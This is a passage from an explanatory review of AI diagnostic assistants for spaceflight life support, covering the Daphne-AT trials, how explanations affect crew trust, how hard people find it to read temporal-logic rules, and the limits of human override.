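For the last two steps, it uses a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. Selva, Josan and colleagues, in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, describe a graph with several hundred items and links. The graph connects life-support components to the anomalies that can affect them, and those anomalies to the procedures that resolve them. The team took most of this information from procedures for HERA, the Human Exploration Research Analog, a mock habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews live as if on a space mission.

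Several causes can fit the same readings. Later versions of Daphne-AT give each cause a likelihood and can add reasons for it. Like Livingstone, Daphne-AT relies on people to describe the possible faults beforehand.

The first version could not use the crew's own observations. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a clogged filter and a faulty sensor that produce the same telemetry. It describes a planned version that would prompt a crew member to look at the filter and then update its diagnosis. Suppose the two causes are equally likely, and an inspection is wrong one time in ten, whether the filter is clogged or clean. If the filter looks clean, the probability of a clog falls from 50 to 10 per cent. The inspection serves the same purpose as the second gas sensor in the carbon dioxide example.

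### Twelve people in a laboratory

*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (2021) describes the team's first study, a pilot with five people. The team had built 18 scenarios in which one or more components fail. The participants trained for two hours, then completed one session with Daphne-AT and one without.

*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes the first full trial, which had the same two kinds of session. The 12 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and an average age of 24.8. They worked in a virtual 3D model of HERA and had limited time to resolve five life-support anomalies in each session, such as a failure of the unit that removes carbon dioxide. Afterwards they filled in standard questionnaires on their mental workload, trust in the assistant and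 situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on).

| Measure | Without Daphne-AT | With Daphne-AT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| anomalies resolved, out of five | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.002 |
| mental workload (lower is better) | 65.97 | 45.53 | 0.002 |
| situation awareness (higher is better) | 4.41 | 5.19 | 0.052 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the first two differences are significant and the third is narrowly not significant. More than 70 per cent of the 12 participants (at least nine) considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy.

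This is good evidence that the assistant helped beginners with these tasks, but it is less clear which part of it helped. Daphne-AT detected the anomaly, suggested a cause and found the procedure, so participants could have done better just by spending less time searching for the right page. The scenarios also favoured the assistant, because the team designed them around HERA's systems and had built the knowledge graph from HERA's procedures.

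### Experienced crews in HERA

The first HERA mission with Daphne-AT ran from October to December 2021. Each of the four crew members worked alone on six scenarios, three with the assistant and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder scenarios, again using the assistant for half of them. Selva and colleagues wrote afterward that all their results so far, from the laboratory and the habitat, showed significant improvements.

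Results from the complete campaign were less favourable. Daphne-AT made no significant difference to the time HERA crews took to resolve anomalies, according to Texas A&M Engineering. The crews included engineers, pilots and other professionals, whereas the laboratory participants were graduate students. This Week in Space's *More AI in Space* (2025), an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Selva, describes the outcome as big benefits in the laboratory and mixed results with experienced crews.

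Sources disagree on the campaign's size. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports four 45-day missions with 16 people in total, while Texas A&M Engineering mentions eight crews of four. The smaller number is probably right, because *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*, a separate study in the same campaign, also had 16 crew members on four missions.

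Selva attributes part of the difference between the laboratory and habitat results to training and experience. The HERA crews had more time with the assistant and more chances to resolve different anomalies, and the researchers had only a limited number of anomalies to present. Someone who already knows which procedure to use gains little from an assistant that finds it. A trained crew may be just as fast with a familiar emergency chart as with AI.

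People could speak to Daphne-AT in the laboratory, but speech recognition became much less accurate in the HERA habitat, probably because of echoes. The program also had to distinguish words such as "two", "to" and "too". Dutta and colleagues eventually dropped the speech interface for the campaign, even though the crews needed to use the assistant while their hands were busy with hardware. The crews therefore tested a less convenient assistant than the team had intended.

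The result might also reflect the small number of participants. A study in which 16 people each try both conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and would often miss a smaller one. The finding therefore doesn't prove that the assistant made no difference. It also can't show whether experience or the habitat mattered more, because both changed at once. To separate their effects, researchers would have to test students in HERA or professionals in the laboratory.

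*Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) compares trust scores from the laboratory and HERA. The average was 30.67 in the laboratory, 25.95 when HERA crew members worked alone and 30.60 when they worked as a group, each with a standard error of about 3. The 4.7-point gap between the laboratory and the solo sessions is weak evidence that experts trust an assistant less than novices do, because it is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.2 and could easily be chance. The group sessions involved harder problems as well as more people, so the higher score there doesn't show that working together increases trust.

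### Adding explanations and wrong answers

The early trials compared people with and without an assistant. In 2022 the team began to test the explanations separately. In *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) gave participants a diagnosis and a recommendation in both sessions, but an explanation of the diagnosis in only one. They measured performance, trust, workload and situation awareness. Because the assistant found the procedure for participants in both sessions, that help cannot account for any improvement in the session with the explanation.

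*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that kept this comparison and also varied how often the assistant was right. The researchers divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session with explanations and one without. The researchers recorded how many anomalies each person diagnosed correctly and how long this took, and used questionnaires for the other measures.

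| Measure | Did explanations raise it? | Did the assistant's accuracy affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| performance | yes | yes |
| trust in the assistant | yes | no significant effect |
| situation awareness | yes | no significant effect |
| confidence in one's own answer | yes | yes |

Accuracy also affected workload. The trust results are worrying because participants trusted the assistant more when it explained itself, but the study found no sign that they trusted an inaccurate assistant less than an accurate one.

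This result warrants caution. Each participant worked with only one level of accuracy, so none could compare a good assistant with a poor one. If the groups were equal, each had ten people. Groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so a moderate effect on trust could have gone unnoticed. The questionnaire also measured reported trust, which may differ from how often people follow bad advice.

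### When the assistant is unsure

When an assistant finds two causes equally plausible, it can present one as the answer or say that the diagnosis is uncertain. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's next experiment, on how to communicate that uncertainty. Each participant completed two sessions. In one, Daphne gave "basic" explanations, which described each cause's likelihood in words. In the other, it gave "advanced" explanations, with numerical likelihoods and detailed reasons. Both sessions included some cases with a fairly clear diagnosis and some without. The researchers measured performance, trust, reliance on the recommendations, satisfaction and confidence.

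Participants did significantly worse when uncertainty was high. The advanced explanations improved performance most in those cases, which makes sense. If a basic explanation labels both the filter and the sensor as "likely" causes, a crew member may simply pick the first. An advanced explanation might give 55 per cent for the filter and 45 per cent for the sensor, and list the readings that fit both. The crew member would then know that the two are almost equally likely and that an inspection is worth the time.

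However, the two explanations differed in both their numbers and their reasons, so the trial can't show which helped. This matters for a habitat's display because a number takes a second to read, while a detailed justification may take a minute. A trial could separate the two effects by comparing four versions: words alone, numbers alone, words with reasons, and numbers with reasons.

Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) at the University of Colorado compared types of explanation in a simulator where the situation changes while people work, in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*. They measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and which type of explanation people preferred. Reading an explanation has a drawback in a dynamic task because the situation keeps changing while the person reads. Measuring preference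 separately from performance is useful because a crew might choose a display that does not help it, as happened in the experiments on formal rules described below.

### Better decisions and greater trust

Explanations raised both performance and trust in the 2025 trial, but performance and trust don't always rise together. Suppose a crew member faces 100 anomalies and, when she rejects the assistant's diagnosis, finds the right one herself 60 per cent of the time. The table uses invented figures to compare three situations.

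| Explanation | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Correct decisions if the assistant is right 70 times | Correct decisions if it is right 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 80% | 68 | 44 |
| persuasive | 100% | 100% | 70 | 40 |
| informative | 90% | 40% | 78 | 60 |

A persuasive explanation makes her accept every diagnosis. This slightly improves her decisions with the better assistant, but with the worse one she does worse than she would with no explanation. An informative explanation helps her notice mistakes. With the better assistant, she accepts 75 of the 100 diagnoses, down from 80 without an explanation, but makes ten more correct decisions. A researcher who measured only acceptance would conclude that this explanation had failed.

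Doctors are also prone to misplaced trust, meaning trust that doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI system that gave no explanation, a written explanation, a map highlighting parts of the image, or both text and map. The written explanations led to overreliance, while the combination of text and map was the most useful. An explanation full of mistakes did harm even when the AI's answer was correct. Reading X-rays is different from repairing a life-support system, but people using Daphne-AT also have to understand and judge its justifications under pressure.

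Explanations may also be least reliable when a crew most needs them. *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* tests LIME and SHAP, two common methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a learned detector's output. In simulations of failing thrusters and reaction wheels, both methods identified the right inputs when the fault was severe, but they became less accurate as the fault became subtler. A crew can often notice a severe fault without help, but has little other evidence when the fault is subtle, and may be unable to tell from a list of contributing sensors that the list is wrong.

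Li and Groth, in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, add that a model can detect a fault correctly and still confuse its cause with its symptoms. In the habitat, high carbon dioxide is a symptom of a failed fan. A display that gave the carbon dioxide level as the reason for the alarm would be correct, but a crew member who mistook the high level for the cause of the fault might start the spare scrubber and never check the fan.

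### Can people read a temporal-logic rule?

Written rules seem to avoid these problems, because a formula has an exact meaning that anyone can compare with what the engineers wanted. Many researchers have therefore described formal specifications as "interpretable", meaning that people can understand them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers published between 2012 and 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. Three cited social science research in support, and none had tested the claim on people other than its own authors.

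Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with signal temporal logic (STL), which is similar to MLTL but applies directly to numbers such as a robot's position. The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers in formal methods. Each participant saw 30 small grid maps from a game of capture the flag, each with a rule for the blue robot's movements. To win, the robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting too close to any red robots, which never moved. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

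- every path that the rule allows wins the game;
- no path can satisfy the rule;
- the rule allows at least one path that loses.

They saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

On average, participants answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. They preferred the English text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle.

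Participants judged sound rules correctly more than half the time, but they were wrong more than half the time about rules that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have looked for one winning path and stopped once they found it. This bias is especially dangerous in a safety review, where the purpose is to find the cases in which a rule fails.

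The carbon dioxide rule shows how easy this mistake is:

always[0,M] (high implies eventually[0,5] spare on).

Most readers will imagine that the gas level rises, the spare scrubber starts within ten minutes and the air improves. But the rule also allows the spare to run for one sample, stop for the next five and then repeat the cycle. Every ten-minute window would then contain one sample with the spare on, so a monitor would never report a violation. If the main scrubber has failed, the crew's breath adds 15 ppm a minute and the spare only cancels this for two minutes in every 12. The level would rise by 750 ppm an hour. One remedy is

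always[0,M] (high implies eventually[0,5] always[0,30] spare on),

which keeps the spare on for an hour once it has started.

Neither version helps if the gas sensor is stuck at 4,960 ppm, because then "high" is never true. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) shows the same problem with a rule that every request must lead to a grant, which holds trivially if no request arrives.

Experience with formal methods helped somewhat in the STL experiment, but the 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. An engineer reviewing a specification for a habitat could therefore be certain that a rule is correct when it has a gap.

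Checking a single run is easier. In the studies behind *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, scores were higher than in their own experiment, though some participants again had more trouble with traces that didn't satisfy the formula than with traces that did. A proof tree, such as the one for the late scrubber, concerns one trace, so a crew may be able to follow it even if nobody aboard could list everything the rule permits.

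The percentages should not be applied to spaceflight, because most participants were new to the task, they worked alone, and little depended on their answers. Engineers on a real project know the system and review each other's work. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that formal rules are inherently easy to understand. Because a rule's meaning is exact, a computer can work out its consequences, but a person who reads the rule may not see them.

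### Making people show their work

Siu's group next tested whether people judge a rule better when they have to explore it first. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues recruited 55 people for a similar game with only two possible answers. One group just answered. The other two groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rule before they could call it sound, or one losing path before they could call it flawed. In one of these two groups, a runtime monitor checked each path and rejected any that broke the rule.

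| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| only answered | 62% | 20 minutes |
| drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| drew paths, feedback from a monitor | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although drawing paths took almost twice as long. The scores were higher than the 45 per cent in the earlier experiment, but with two possible answers, guessing would score 50 per cent. The group that only answered scored 12 percentage points above chance, the same as in the first study.

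Without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths that participants drew broke the rule they were supposed to obey. Participants who understood a rule could also misjudge it. When a rule was flawed, those who answered wrongly tended to have drawn three winning paths that obeyed the rule and missed the losing one it also allowed. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing examples may have focused people on a small part of what the rule allowed.

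Adding reviewers would not necessarily fix this. If three people each have a 65 per cent chance of being right and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 72 per cent of the time. But if a shared bias leaves each person only a 40 per cent chance of spotting a flawed rule, the majority spots it only 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer.

Computers can help people by finding the awkward cases. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating paths that only just satisfy a rule, since these are likely to show where the rule fails to match its purpose. WEST already does something similar for MLTL. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a study of rules for automated driving, describes a tool called STL Debugger that produces an example signal for any formula. Its developers found it useful for their own formulas, even though they had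 backgrounds in logic.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes a method in which people label example traces as acceptable or not and answer questions in ordinary language, so they never have to read the formula. For the scrubber, a program could hold both versions of the rule and look for a trace that satisfies only one of them, such as one in which the spare starts in time but stops after two minutes. An engineer would reject that trace at once, and the program would keep the stricter rule. This works only if the stricter rule is among the candidates.

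More exact explanations still need to be tested with people. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, describe a way to compute which events guarantee a verdict and which changes would reverse it. They consider explanations essential for debugging and trust. Their experiments, run on real event logs, can show that a program finds explanations efficiently, but only an experiment with people can show whether those explanations improve anyone's judgement. Chechik, Kang and colleagues write in a report on a seminar about specifications that researchers still understand little about how to check that a specification matches what its user intended.

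### An override that may come too late

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, a 2026 study at Colorado State University, surveyed a specialised group of 123 people and received 25 replies. Most respondents had been astronauts or had lived in mock missions like those in HERA. The respondents preferred AI as an assistant under human supervision, and none favoured fully autonomous decisions. They valued explanations highly and considered it essential that a person can always override the system. They wanted the AI to be closer to perfect in more severe situations.

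Twenty-five replies are not enough to show what all 123 people think. If 12 of the 123 favoured full autonomy, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 6 per cent of the time. People also chose whether to reply, so the sample was not random, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond.

Even so, a human override is hard to guarantee on the missions that most need autonomy. People on Earth would often respond too late, and even a crew on board may not have enough time. Schiaparelli's software released the parachute three seconds after it began to use the radar. A person aboard would have had to notice the impossible altitude, reject it and take over in that time. AstroForge's Autonomy-1 will have no crew and, if all goes to plan, will receive no commands from the ground.

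A life-support fault usually leaves more time. At 15 ppm a minute, the carbon dioxide in the example habitat would take more than five hours to double from 5,000 ppm, which is long enough to wake someone, show them the evidence and wait for a decision. Designers could therefore give the crew a veto for slow problems and have people agree on the response to fast ones before the mission. Gateway's adjustable autonomy would have met the respondents' wishes while a crew was aboard, but for most of the year nobody would have been there to override the system.

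An override also helps only if people know when to use it. Suppose an automatic system takes 1,000 actions and 50 of them are wrong. If the crew cancels half of the wrong actions and a tenth of the right ones, it prevents 25 mistakes and introduces up to 95 new ones. Whether the override helps overall depends on how serious those mistakes are. Delaying an experiment needlessly does little harm, but a crew that stops the system from correctly clearing smoke from a cabin could die.

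All 25 respondents wanted to help develop and train the systems they would use. In such training, instructors could include wrong diagnoses with convincing explanations and record how often crews accept them. Crews would learn what the assistant's mistakes look like, and engineers could measure reliance from crews' behavior rather than from a questionnaire.
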